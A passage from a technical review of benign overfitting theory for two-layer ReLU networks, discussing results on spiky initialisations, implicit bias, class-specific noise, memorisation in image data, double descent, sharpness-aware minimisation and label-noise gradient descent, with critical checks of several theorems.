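The biases are essential here, although Kondo found that a bias can make the conditions of the linear theory stricter. A two-neuron network without biases needs one neuron of each sign to fit data with at least one wrong label. If its output on $x$ is positive, the positive neuron is active on $x$ and inactive on $-x$, so the output on $-x$ can't be positive. The network is therefore wrong on at least half of all inputs. Wider networks without biases can fail in the same way. When the training inputs are exactly perpendicular and ten labels are wrong, some KKT point has an error of at least 49.9%, whatever the width.

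The paper's theorems do not cover dimensions between one and $n^2$, so none applies to a fixed dimension above one. In experiments with 500 and 2,000 training examples and 1,000 neurons, Kornowski and colleagues found that the error changed gradually with dimension. It was roughly proportional to $p$ in low dimension and close to zero in high dimension, except at noise rates near 50%, where it stayed well above zero. Networks with 50 and 3,000 neurons gave almost the same curves.

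For regression in one dimension, the outcome also depends on how error is measured. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2024) proved in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* that the ReLU network with the smallest weights overfits in a tempered way under the average absolute error. Under other measures, the overfitting can be catastrophic. A few tall, narrow peaks between training examples add little to the average absolute error but can add a great deal to the average squared error.

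### Ridge regression plus spikes

In *A Classical View on Benign Overfitting* (2025, revised November 2026), Park, Kasiviswanathan and Blöbaum prove that a two-layer ReLU network can overfit benignly in regression with inputs of any fixed dimension $d \ge 2$. They do this by choosing initial weights that already contain very local neurons.

The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. The target is $f^*(x)$, the average label at $x$, which can be any bounded function. The excess risk is the average squared difference between the network and $f^*$. Gradient flow on the squared loss trains the first layer, which starts with two kinds of neurons:

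- **Global neurons** have Gaussian weights and a bias of −1. About 16% of them are active on any given input.
- **Local neurons** each point at a random place on the sphere and are active only on a small cap around it. The caps shrink as $n$ grows, so that with high probability no cap contains two training inputs.

Every neuron has a twin with the same weights and the opposite output sign, so the network's output starts at zero.

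The network is wide enough to stay in the lazy regime, so its training follows a kernel method. The kernel value for two inputs depends on the neurons that are active on both. For the $n$ training inputs, the global neurons produce a full kernel matrix, $G$. No local neuron is active on more than one training input, so the local neurons add only to the diagonal. The combined matrix is proportional to $G + rI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $r$ measures the influence of the local neurons relative to the global ones.

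The same matrix appears in ridge regression, which minimises the average squared training error plus a penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$ on complicated functions. Here the penalty is $\lambda = r/n$. If $\hat f$ is the ridge solution for the global neurons' kernel, an infinitely wide network ends up at

$$f_\infty(x) = \hat f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - \hat f(x_i)\big)\,\psi_i(x)$$

where $\psi_i$ is a spike with height 1 at $x_i$ that falls to zero before it reaches any other training input. Ridge regression doesn't fit the noisy labels exactly, and the spikes supply whatever is missing. This is again a simple part plus a spiky part, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin described it, but the spikes are narrow in space instead of lying in spare directions. (Haas and colleagues had studied spikes as a route to benign overfitting in fixed dimension in 2023.)

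The spikes cover less than a share $1/n$ of the sphere, so they hardly affect the excess risk. The rest of the error comes from the ridge solution, whose expected excess risk is at most

$$\Big(1+\frac1r\Big)^2 A(r/n) + \frac{3\sigma^2}{r}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise and $A(\lambda)$ is the smallest value of $\|f-f^*\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|^2$ over all functions $f$ that the kernel can represent. The first norm is the root mean square difference on new inputs. A larger $r$ averages out more noise, and a smaller $r/n$ allows a closer approximation to $f^*$. If $r$ grows with $n$ but more slowly, for example like $\sqrt n$, both terms go to zero.

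The guarantee applies at every time after a certain point in training, and also to the final network, which fits every noisy label exactly. Park and colleagues give explicit requirements:

- **Sample size:** for an excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have $n \ge 2C\log(48C/\delta)$ with $C = \max\{1024/\varepsilon,\; 20480\,B^2/\varepsilon^2\}$. Here $B$ is the kernel norm of some function that matches $f^*$ to within a squared error of $\varepsilon/32$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $B = 1$, this is about 88 million examples.
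- **Width:** for fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the number of neurons grows like $n^9$ or $n^{6+8/(d-1)}$, whichever is larger. In three dimensions this is $n^{10}$.
- **Training time:** the time grows like $n^3$, up to logarithms.

These conditions are sufficient, but Park and colleagues do not determine the best possible ones. If the kernel can represent $f^*$ exactly, both the training error and the excess risk fall at the rate $1/\sqrt n$.

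They illustrate the result in three dimensions with a linear target and noise of $\pm 1/4$. As $n$ rises from 250 to 4,000, the average excess risk falls from 14% of the noise variance to 0.6%. These figures come from the kernel formula for infinite width. A finite network of the size the theorem requires would be impossible to train, since $n^{10}$ is $10^{30}$ for 1,000 examples.

### How far this is from ordinary training

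Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs in three dimensions, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $r = \sqrt n$. If the sphere were the size of the Earth, each local neuron would be active only inside a circle about 200 metres in radius. About one neuron in 60 billion would be global. More than 99.9999% of the local neurons would not be active on any training input, so training would never change them.

With ordinary random weights and small biases, a neuron is active on roughly half of the sphere, regardless of the number of examples. The construction therefore proves that benign overfitting is possible for a trained ReLU network in fixed dimension, but whoever sets the initial weights must build in the spikes, which requires knowing $n$. Park and colleagues list as an open question whether such local neurons can develop during training from initial weights that don't depend on $n$. Experiments by Kornowski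 and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since ordinary networks showed tempered overfitting in low dimension.

### The 2024 theorem for ordinary initial weights

In an earlier paper, from 2024, the same three researchers claimed a result without special neurons. The network has ordinary Gaussian weights and no biases, and it is in the lazy regime. The paper assumes that $d$ is well above $\log n$ and that $n$ is at least a large multiple of $d$. For any bounded $f^*$ and any bounded noise, according to the paper, the training error and the excess risk are both at most $\varepsilon$ when training stops at a chosen time. That time is about $8d\log(2/\varepsilon)$ if $f^*$ is close to linear.

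The claim about the training error conflicts with a result in the 2026 revision. For a fixed kernel with $K(x,x)\le\kappa$, Park and colleagues prove there that the expected training error after time $t$ is at least

$$\sigma^2 - 2\sigma\sqrt{\kappa t/n}$$

so fitting the noise takes a time of order $n$. The stopping time in the 2024 theorem doesn't depend on $n$.

A direct calculation shows how large the conflict is. In a very wide lazy network, gradient flow reduces the squared training error along $n$ perpendicular directions, each at its own exponential rate. In the setting of the 2024 paper, these rates add up to 2, so their average is $2/n$. Suppose a fair coin toss sets each label to +1 or −1, so that $f^*$ is zero, and take $n = 1{,}000\,d$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The theorem gives a training error of at most 0.000025 at the stopping time, but the average rate implies that the expected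 error is still at least 0.92, so the network has hardly begun to fit the noise.

The claim to cover any bounded $f^*$ also fails. Since $\sigma(z) = (z+|z|)/2$, a two-layer ReLU network without biases is the sum of a linear function and an even one (a function with the same value at $x$ and $-x$). It can't approximate the sign of $x_1x_2x_3$, for example, and its best approximation is zero everywhere. The revised construction avoids both problems by including biases, which let the global neurons' kernel approximate any target, and by using local neurons and a much longer training time, which let the network fit the noise.

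### Which interpolating solution gradient descent selects

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how close ReLU regression comes to this solution in high dimension. Their main theorems cover networks with one or two neurons, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss.

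The labels can be any numbers whose absolute values lie between two positive constants. The inputs must be spread over many directions. In the notation of the linear theory, the effective rank $r_0$ must be at least of order $n^{1.5}$ and $R_0$ at least of order $n^2$. If all directions have the same variance, these conditions again require $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$.

Suitable small initial weights make one positive and one negative neuron both active on every training example. After one training step, the positive neuron is active only on the examples with positive labels and the negative neuron only on the others. These sets stay the same for the rest of training because the inputs are nearly orthogonal. Training each neuron then amounts to linear regression on its own examples, and together the two neurons fit every label.

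The initial condition matters because a single neuron with random initial weights may start out inactive on an example with a positive label. In the simulations by Lai and colleagues, the neuron stayed inactive on such examples and the network never fitted them.

They prove that each neuron ends up at a distance of order $\sqrt{n/s_0}$ from the shortest solution, where $s_0$ is the total variance of the inputs, provided that labels of both signs are common. This distance, which they call close, is small in absolute terms, but the shortest solution has a length of the same order, because memorising one label of size 1 takes a squared length of about $1/s_0$. The relative distance therefore doesn't shrink as the dimension grows. The distance arises in the first step, which pushes the positive neuron's response to the negatively labelled examples well below zero, when a response of zero would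 be enough.

Lai and colleagues don't bound the test error, but these lengths largely determine it. If all $d$ directions have variance 1, a neuron of length $\sqrt{n/d}$ typically responds to a new input with a value of about that size. With 100 examples and a million dimensions, the network fits labels of size 1 exactly but outputs about 0.01 on new inputs, no matter how the labels depend on the inputs, so its squared error is about the same as if it always predicted zero.

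Benign linear regression relies on a few strong directions, and the condition on $r_0$ excludes them. In the earlier example, with 1,000 training examples and ten such directions, $r_0$ is 110. The theorem would require $r_0$ to be at least about 30,000, even with a constant of 1.

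## Noise that differs between classes, and evidence from image data

In the theorems so far, the noise in an input has the same distribution whatever the label. Memorising it therefore can't help, and below the 2023 threshold it ruins the predictions. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, argue that this doesn't fit practice, because large networks rarely fail in this way and memorising unusual examples seems to improve accuracy on image data. They attribute this to differences in the noise between classes in real data, so a network that memorises the noise learns something about the classes.

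The claim that harmful overfitting is rare may hold only when nearly all labels are correct. Xu and Chen's model has no wrong labels, and the image networks of Zhang and colleagues got steadily worse as the share of wrong labels grew.

### When memorising an example helps

The evidence that memorisation helps comes from Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They measure how far a training algorithm memorises example $i$ by

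$$\text{mem}(i) = P\big(h(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training with } i\big) - P\big(h(x_i)=y_i \text{ after training without } i\big)$$

where $h$ is the trained network and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. A typical photo of a bee scores about 0, because a network trained on the other photos recognises it anyway. A mislabelled photo that the network fits scores close to 1.

Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data, because retraining without each example in turn would take millions of runs. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't. They did this for ImageNet (a large collection of photos), CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

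About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. So the memorised images improved test accuracy more than random images did, even though they included outliers and mislabelled photos.

In a second experiment, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class, where training on the first raised the chance of classifying the second correctly by at least 15 percentage points. When they removed the training images in these pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of this loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Each of these training images therefore helped with one or a few similar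 test images and hardly affected the rest.

(The strongest effects, above 40 points, almost always came from near-duplicates or photos taken together, which is an artefact of how people collected the data. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller than that, and most of those pairs show similar scenes from different sets of photos.)

They attribute this to a long tail of rare subpopulations within classes, some with only one example in the training set. Nothing in the data distinguishes such an example from a mislabelled one, so an algorithm that does not fit outliers also fails to learn the rare subpopulations.

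This claim differs from benign overfitting, which means only that memorisation does little harm. Feldman and Zhang point out that where interpolation is provably near-optimal, some non-interpolating method is too, so these theorems can't explain why anyone would want to interpolate. This holds for the 2023 data model, where a network can predict very well without memorising anything.

### A noise matrix for each class

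Xu and Chen keep the two patches but allow a fixed number $K$ of classes. Class $k$ has its own signal vector $u_k$, and the signals are perpendicular to one another. The noise patch of an example in class $k$ is

$$\xi = A_k\zeta$$

where $\zeta$ has $d$ independent coordinates with mean zero and variance 1, and the matrix $A_k$ determines in which directions the noise of class $k$ varies. The noise is always perpendicular to the signals. In a plain-language summary, Xu and Chen give the example of photos of rare birds, whose visual noise differs from that in photos of common dogs.

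The network has $m$ ReLU neurons for each class. The output $F_k$ is the summed response of class $k$'s neurons to the two patches, divided by $m$. The network predicts the class with the largest output. Gradient descent minimises the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to several classes.

Whether memorised noise helps depends on how much a new noise patch overlaps with the memorised ones. For independent noise patches $\xi$ from class $k$ and $\xi'$ from class $j$, the average squared overlap is

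$$\mathbb E\,\langle \xi,\xi'\rangle^2 = \|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. If class $k$ has $n_k$ training examples, the noise correlation ratio is

$$\Gamma_{k,j} = \frac{n_k\,\|A_k^\top A_k\|_F^2}{n_j\,\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2}$$

Neurons of class $k$ and class $j$ both respond to a new example from class $k$. Those of class $k$ have memorised $n_k$ noise patches, and those of class $j$ have memorised $n_j$ others. The ratio compares the squared typical sizes of the two responses. If the classes have the same size and the same noise, the ratio is 1 and memorised noise does not help.

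### Two routes to a low test error

According to Theorem 1, training reduces the loss to any chosen $\varepsilon$, and the error on class $k$ then depends on two quantities. The constants $C_1$, $C_2$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ don't depend on the data.

- **Through the signal:** if $n_k^2\|u_k\|^4 \ge C_1\,n_j\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2$ for every other class $j$, the error on class $k$ is at most $\sum_{j\ne k}\exp\!\left(-c_1\dfrac{n_k^2\|u_k\|^4}{n_j\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2}\right)$.
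- **Through the noise:** if $\Gamma_{k,j}\ge C_2$ for every other class $j$, the error on the "$L$-long-tailed" examples of class $k$ is at most $\sum_{j\ne k}\exp(-c_2L^2\,\Gamma_{k,j})$.
- **Harmful case:** if the signal is too weak for the first route and the noise correlation ratio is also small, the error on class $k$ is at least a positive constant.

The first route generalises the 2023 result. If the noise has the same variance $\sigma_p^2$ in every direction, $\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2$ is about $\sigma_p^4d$, and for classes of equal size the exponent becomes $n\|u_k\|^4/(\sigma_p^4d)$ up to a constant. The theorem also covers unequal class sizes, more than two classes and non-Gaussian noise.

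But Xu and Chen assume that all labels are correct, which makes the training set easier to fit. The signals alone are enough to fit these labels, so their reference network has learned the signals and memorised nothing, the opposite of the one in the 2023 proof.

The number $n_j$ is in the denominator of both exponents, so more data for one class weakens the guarantee for another. Suppose classes $k$ and $j$ have 100 examples each and squared overlaps within class $k$ are ten times as large as those between the classes, so that $\Gamma_{k,j}$ is 10. With another 900 examples of class $j$, $\Gamma_{k,j}$ falls to 1, because the neurons of class $j$ have memorised ten times as many noise patches and respond more strongly to the noise in a new example of class $k$.

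Xu and Chen connect this with a 2020 experimental finding by Sagawa and colleagues that discarding some of the majority group's data can reduce the error on a minority group. The theorem only partly supports the connection, because a weaker upper bound doesn't imply a higher error. The theorem does imply a higher error for class $k$ as a whole if $n_j$ grows enough to move the class from the first case to the third. But it gives no lower bound on the error for the long-tailed examples, which the claim is about.

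The theorem also limits how much the classes can differ. One of its conditions requires $\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F$ to be at least $1/C$ times $\|A_k^\top A_k\|_F$, where $C$ is a large constant. For classes of equal size, $\Gamma_{k,j}$ is then at most $C^2$. As stated, the condition rules out classes whose noise varies in completely separate directions, the case where memorised noise should help most.

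### Which examples count as long-tailed

The second route covers only some test examples, so its meaning depends on which ones. Take a new example from class $k$ with noise patch $\xi$, and let $w_R$ be the sum of the weight vectors of all class-$k$ neurons that are active on $\xi$. The example is $L$-long-tailed if, up to a constant factor,

$$\langle w_R,\xi\rangle \;\ge\; L\,\|A_k^\top w_R\|$$

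The left side is $m$ times the noise patch's contribution to the correct output $F_k$. The norm on the right is the standard deviation of the response of a fixed weight vector $w_R$ to random class-$k$ noise. So the definition selects the test examples whose noise produces a strong response in the neurons of the correct class.

A network classifies an example correctly if the output for the correct class is larger than all the others. The definition already guarantees that this output is large, which is much of what the bound ought to explain. The proof uses the guarantee directly and then only has to show that the other outputs are smaller. The factor $L^2$ in the exponent also comes from the definition. $L$ measures how strongly the correct neurons respond, so a larger $L$ almost has to reduce the error, although Xu and Chen read the factor as showing that examples further out in the tail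 benefit more from memorised noise.

The proof does show that, after training, the neurons of class $k$ typically respond to class-$k$ noise more strongly than the neurons of class $j$ do, by a factor of about $\sqrt{\Gamma_{k,j}}$. The network picked up this pattern by memorising individual examples, even though nothing in training favoured learning the noise as a feature of the class.

The selected examples also needn't be rare. If the noise is Gaussian and one direction dominates it, about 62% of a class satisfies the inequality for $L = 0.5$ and about 5% for $L = 2$. The selected examples also differ from the ones Feldman and Zhang describe. A photo from a subpopulation missing from the training set would get a weak response from the correct neurons, so the definition would exclude it. Xu and Chen defend their definition by noting that Feldman and Zhang's scores also depend on trained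 models. But networks usually misclassify a training image with a high memorisation score unless they have trained on it, which makes it nearly the opposite of a new image that already gets a strong correct response.

The restriction might not be necessary when the class-specific noise varies in many directions. Each neuron memorises a different subset of the noise patches, so some neurons of the correct class would probably respond to almost any new patch from that class. Proving this would support Xu and Chen's explanation much more strongly.

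These results are consistent with the 2023 theorem. If the noise of two classes varies in different directions, a noise patch contains information about the label, and a classifier with access to the matrices $A_k$ could use it even without any signal. Part of this noise would therefore count as signal in the 2023 model. Xu and Chen show that a network can learn such information from the variation around a fixed signal vector.

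### Simulations with five classes

Their synthetic experiments use five classes, 1,000 dimensions, 100 neurons per class and, in the main grid, 100 training examples per class. They train each network by gradient descent for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) with a learning rate of 0.05. The signal length ranges from 0.001 to 3.8 and the noise correlation ratio from 1 to 1,400.

Test accuracy rises with both quantities. When the ratio is high, accuracy is close to optimal even when the signal length is almost zero, with Gaussian as well as uniform noise. In two other grids, the number of examples per class varies from 10 to 200. More examples improve accuracy when the network has to rely on the signal, but make little difference when the signal length is $10^{-6}$ and only the noise distinguishes the classes. Both results agree with the theorem, since $\Gamma_{k,j}$ depends on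 the relative sizes of the classes, not the total number of examples.

Xu and Chen get the high ratios by raising one eigenvalue of $A_k$ and leaving its other nonzero eigenvalues at 0.5. If the directions of the raised eigenvalues are perpendicular across classes, a ratio of 1,400 requires an eigenvalue of about 28. A noise patch then has a typical length of 28 along that one direction and about 16 in the other 994 directions combined. Such a patch is very nearly a second signal vector with a random sign and size, and detecting it resembles the XOR problem of Meng and colleagues, where each class also contains a vector and its mirror image.

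The theorem doesn't cover such noise, because another of its conditions rules out noise dominated by a single direction. With $C = 1$ and a failure probability of 1%, that condition would allow a ratio of only about 1.2 in this design. The theorem also requires at least ten times as many neurons per class as training examples, which here means 5,000 neurons per class instead of 100.

It isn't clear that the networks overfitted. With the published settings and a ratio near 1, twenty full-batch steps of memorisation would raise the correct output on a training example by only about 0.002, while the random initial outputs of two classes typically differ by about 0.02. Either the code scaled the updates differently from the formulas, or these networks were far from interpolating the training data. The heatmaps support the claim that networks can learn class-specific covariance, but they show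 only test accuracy, so they provide little evidence about memorisation.

### Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The covariance matrix of the noise in class $k$ is $A_kA_k^\top$, so one can estimate the overlaps from a dataset without training a network. Xu and Chen did this for MNIST and reported large noise correlation ratios, which their second route requires.

Digits of different classes unsurprisingly vary in different ways, because the slant of a 1 and the loop of a 2 change different pixels. Real images also differ from their class average in many features that a person would use to recognise them, so this variation isn't noise in the sense of the earlier theorems. MNIST is also a poor test of the long-tail explanation. Feldman and Zhang found only 35 high-influence pairs there, involving 0.33% of the test images, and included the dataset to show that memorisation matters less when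 images vary little.

Xu and Chen also turn the covariance into a score for individual images:

$$\text{infl}(x) = \|\hat\Sigma(S_y)\|_F^2 - \|\hat\Sigma(S_y\setminus\{x\})\|_F^2$$

Here $S_y$ is the set of training images in the same class as $x$, and $\hat\Sigma$ is its estimated covariance matrix. Xu and Chen stress that the score requires no training, whereas Feldman and Zhang had to train thousands of networks. The highest-scoring images look atypical and include scrawled digits and objects that are hard to recognise.

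They then removed part of the training data from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, and ResNet-18, a deeper one, on the rest. Accuracy dropped much more when they removed high-scoring images than when they removed low-scoring ones. This shows that the score identifies useful images, but the comparison favors the score because low-scoring images may be redundant. Random removal, which Feldman and Zhang used as their baseline, would have been a harder test.

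The score also doesn't single out the images that matter in the long-tail explanation. For a large class, it is approximately

$$\text{infl}(x) \approx \frac{2}{n_y}\Big(\tilde x^\top\hat\Sigma\,\tilde x - \|\hat\Sigma\|_F^2\Big)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the image minus the class average. The first term is large when the image deviates from the average in directions in which many other images of the class deviate too. An image that is unusual in a way no other training image shares gets a low score. The removal experiment is therefore evidence that extreme examples of common variation are useful, which fits Xu and Chen's theorem better than it fits Feldman and Zhang's account of rare subpopulations.

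### Training on wrong labels for 100,000 epochs

Xu and Chen's experiments contain no deliberately wrong labels, so they don't test benign overfitting in the sense of the 2023 theorem. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) ran a closer test in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*. They changed the labels of about 30% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to a different class, then trained three fully connected ReLU networks for an extremely long time using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

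| | Hidden layers | Training epochs | Test loss after the wrong labels start to be fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP7 | 6 | 100,000 | rises, then falls again from about epoch 7,000 |
| MLP5 | 4 | 1,000,000 | doesn't rise, no second fall |
| MLP3 | 2 | 1,000,000 | rises, no second fall |

In the largest network, MLP7, the test loss fell, rose and fell again as training continued, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. For the first 100 epochs, the network learned only the correctly labelled images. Between epochs 100 and 7,000 it also learned the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. The test loss then fell, even though the network had already fitted most of the wrong labels and went on to fit them slightly better. This is the same order as in the two-stage theorem of Han and colleagues.

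By the end, all three networks fitted the correct and the wrong labels about equally well, but only MLP7 went through a second descent. Kubo and colleagues conclude that a close fit to noisy data isn't enough for benign overfitting. The same is true in the 2023 theorem, although the outcome there depends on the strength of the signal, while Kubo and colleagues compared different networks on the same data.

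To see how a network can give two similar frog photos different labels, they compared the average activations of correctly labelled and mislabelled images of the same true class. The directions of the two averages diverged during training, especially in the layers near the output. In MLP7 and MLP5 this began around epoch 1,000, when the loss on the wrong labels started to fall steeply. In MLP3 it began around epoch 30,000 and stayed weaker. In MLP7 and MLP5, the activations of correctly classified test images resembled those of correctly labelled training images, and the activations of misclassified test images resembled those of mislabelled training images.

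Feldman and Zhang also found that memorisation happens before the output layer. When they froze the hidden layers of a CIFAR-100 network trained on all the data and retrained only the last layer on subsets, 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network. The separation Kubo and colleagues describe requires later layers that can treat the two kinds of image differently, and the 2023 network has no such layers. This separation can't fully explain the second descent, because MLP5 separated the images about as well as MLP7 but had no second descent.

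They also found that, from about the time of the second descent, a single neuron in MLP7's second hidden layer was more than ten times as active as was typical for that layer. They suggest that it compresses the input patterns and so frees the rest of the network to memorise wrong labels. The evidence is mostly the timing, but similar neurons appeared in the two smaller networks just before epoch 1,000,000 without a second descent. Removing the neuron would have been a more direct test.

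Kubo and colleagues describe the final state of MLP7 as benign overfitting, but a second fall in test loss isn't enough to show this. Test loss can fall because a network becomes less confident in its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. Showing that overfitting is benign also requires a comparison with the best achievable error. All three networks were trained with 30% wrong labels, so there is no network trained on correct labels to show how much the wrong ones reduced accuracy. The experiment does show that fitting more of the wrong labels needn't keep making predictions worse, at a noise rate about 90 times the limit in the 2023 proof and with far fewer input dimensions than training examples. On this evidence, the overfitting could be benign or only tempered.

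## Changing how the network is trained

Below the 2023 threshold, gradient descent can fail even when other weights would make the same network almost always right. The failure depends on the training procedure as well as the data, so another procedure might find those weights.

Training on small random batches leaves the threshold the same, up to constants. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a batch of $B$ examples at each step. They used the data and network of the 2023 theorem, but also allowed more than two patches.

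The proof has to handle batches in which most labels are wrong and the signal coefficient $\gamma$ falls. Chen and colleagues show that enough batches contain enough correct labels for $\gamma$ to grow over time. Partway through a pass over the data, only some examples have been used, so the proof first balances the updates over whole passes and then bounds how much they can differ within a pass.

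### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Each step first moves the weights a distance $\tau$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

$$\hat\epsilon = \tau\,\frac{\nabla L(W)}{\|\nabla L(W)\|}, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L(W+\hat\epsilon)$$

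This takes two gradient computations per step, so it needs about twice as much computation as SGD. The usual explanations for its success rely on the curvature of the loss. Chen and colleagues point out that these explanations don't apply to ReLU networks, where a tiny change in the weights can switch a neuron on or off and abruptly change the gradient.

Their theorem trains the network with SAM first and then with SGD. With $\tau$ of order $m\sqrt B/(\sigma_p\sqrt d)$, the training loss reaches $\varepsilon$ and the test error is at most $p+\varepsilon$, provided that $\|\mu\|$ is at least of order $\sigma_p$, up to logarithmic factors. The ratio $d/n$ no longer matters. In the running example, with $n = 100$, $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\sigma_p = 1$, the required length of $\mu$ falls from about 10 to a small multiple of 1. It can fall little further, because at lengths around $\sigma_p$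 even filters that point exactly along $\mu$ make frequent mistakes.

SAM works here because it switches off memorisation. Suppose a filter matches the label of example $i$ and is active on its noise patch $\xi_i$. Raising the loss means lowering this filter's response to $\xi_i$, so the perturbation subtracts a multiple of $\xi_i$ from the filter. A rough calculation puts the drop in the response at

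$$\frac{\tau\,\sigma_p\sqrt d}{\sqrt{Bm}}$$

With ten filters of each sign and full batches, $\tau$ is about 0.1 and the drop is about 3. The filter's initial response is at most about 1, so the perturbation makes it inactive and the step leaves its noise coefficient unchanged. A filter already inactive on $\xi_i$ receives no update either, because its perturbation contains no multiple of $\xi_i$.

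The same perturbation doesn't stop the network from learning the signal, because the training data contain both $\mu$ and $-\mu$ but not the negative of each noise patch. Wherever the perturbation moves the filter, about half of the examples still update $\gamma$.

Under gradient descent, $\gamma$ stays near $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ because the network soon fits its labels by memorising the noise, and the loss flattens. Under SAM the loss stays steep, so $\gamma$ can reach order 1. For a signal of length 5, the SAM phase must last about $\sigma_p^2d/(n\|\mu\|^2) = 400$ times as long as gradient descent needs to memorise the noise. After this phase, SGD memorises the patches, including those with wrong labels, but by then the signal is far stronger than the disturbance that memorisation causes on new inputs.

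As printed, the theorem sets the standard deviation of the initial weights at about $1/(\sigma_p\sqrt d)$, but its own assumptions cap it at about $\sqrt n/(\sigma_p d)$, which is 100 times smaller in the running example. The larger value may well be harmless after SAM, since the learned signal is much stronger, but the statement needs to be corrected.

### Experiments with SAM

Chen and colleagues trained the network on 20 synthetic examples, varying the dimension from 1,000 to about 20,000 and the signal length up to 10. They ran 100 full-batch steps at a learning rate of 0.01, with $\tau = 0.03$ for SAM, and averaged the test error over ten runs. SAM gave low test error over a much larger range of dimensions and signal lengths than gradient descent did. Raising gradient descent's learning rate to 0.1 or 1, the obvious simpler alternative to SAM, enlarged its range, but not to the size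 of SAM's.

These runs show that SAM finds weaker signals, but all their labels were correct, so they don't test whether SAM can also fit wrong labels harmlessly when the signal is that weak.

The gains were small on real images. The table shows the test accuracy of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 after Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images.

| Variance of the added noise | SGD | SAM | Gain |
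|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.69% | 97.19% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 95.87% | 96.57% | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 92.40% | 93.37% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 79.50% | 80.37% | 0.87 |

They also varied when ImageNet training switched from ordinary steps to SAM. A ResNet-50 reached 76.4% accuracy without SAM. With $\tau = 0.02$, it reached 77.1% when SAM started 10% of the way through training and 76.6% when it started at 90%. With $\tau = 0.05$, SAM didn't help at any starting point. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that SAM matters most early in training, but an earlier start also means more SAM steps. Using SAM for the first tenth of training and then stopping, as in the theorem, would separate the two explanations.

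Later theory hasn't extended this comparison. In *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, Sun and Lin (2026) bound the gap between test and training loss by about $1/n$ for shallow networks with smooth activations, when the data are separable in the features of the lazy regime. Their theorem requires $\tau$ to be at most $1/(\eta T^2)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $T$ is the number of training steps. With 1,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 0.00001. SAM with such a small $\tau$ is almost the same as gradient descent, so the bound can't show an advantage for SAM.

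### Fresh label flips at every step

Deliberately giving the network wrong labels also discourages memorisation and takes less computation. Label-noise gradient descent reverses each training label with probability $p'$ at each step, independently of earlier steps. Because the reversals change from step to step, the network can't memorise them as it can the fixed wrong labels in the 2023 theorem.

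Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, analysed this method for the two-patch model. Their activation is the squared ReLU, the original training labels are all correct, and the noise is exactly perpendicular to $\mu$. They assume that $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is small, which matches the weak-signal condition of Cao and colleagues with $q = 2$. They state two results:

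- **Ordinary gradient descent** brings the training loss below any $\varepsilon$, but the test error is at least 0.24.
- **Label-noise gradient descent** leaves the training loss at a constant level, but the test error is at most $2\exp(-Cd/n^2)$.

The second network doesn't overfit in the usual sense. It may still classify every training example correctly, but it never becomes very confident.

With a squared ReLU, each coefficient grows in proportion to its current size, and for a weak signal the noise coefficients grow faster. Let $g_i$ again be the steepness of the loss at example $i$. With the true label, a step raises the example's noise coefficients in proportion to $g_i$. With a flipped label, it lowers them in proportion to $1-g_i$. The average push is therefore

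$$(1-p')\,g_i - p'(1-g_i) = g_i - p'$$

It vanishes when $g_i = p'$, which corresponds to a margin of $\log\frac{1-p'}{p'}$, or about 2.2 for $p' = 0.1$. Memorisation stalls at this margin but, according to Huang and colleagues, the signal keeps growing exponentially until it dominates on new inputs.

However, the signal coefficient receives the same pushes, added up over the examples. If $g_i$ is close to $p'$ everywhere, the average push on the signal vanishes too, so any advantage for the signal must come from the randomness. The random flips wear down the noise coefficients, just as a number that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up at 99% of its starting value. The noise coefficients therefore settle slightly below the balance point. This keeps $g_i$ a little above $p'$ and leaves a small steady push on the signal. The signal coefficient is worn down less by its own fluctuations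 because they average out over $n$ examples.

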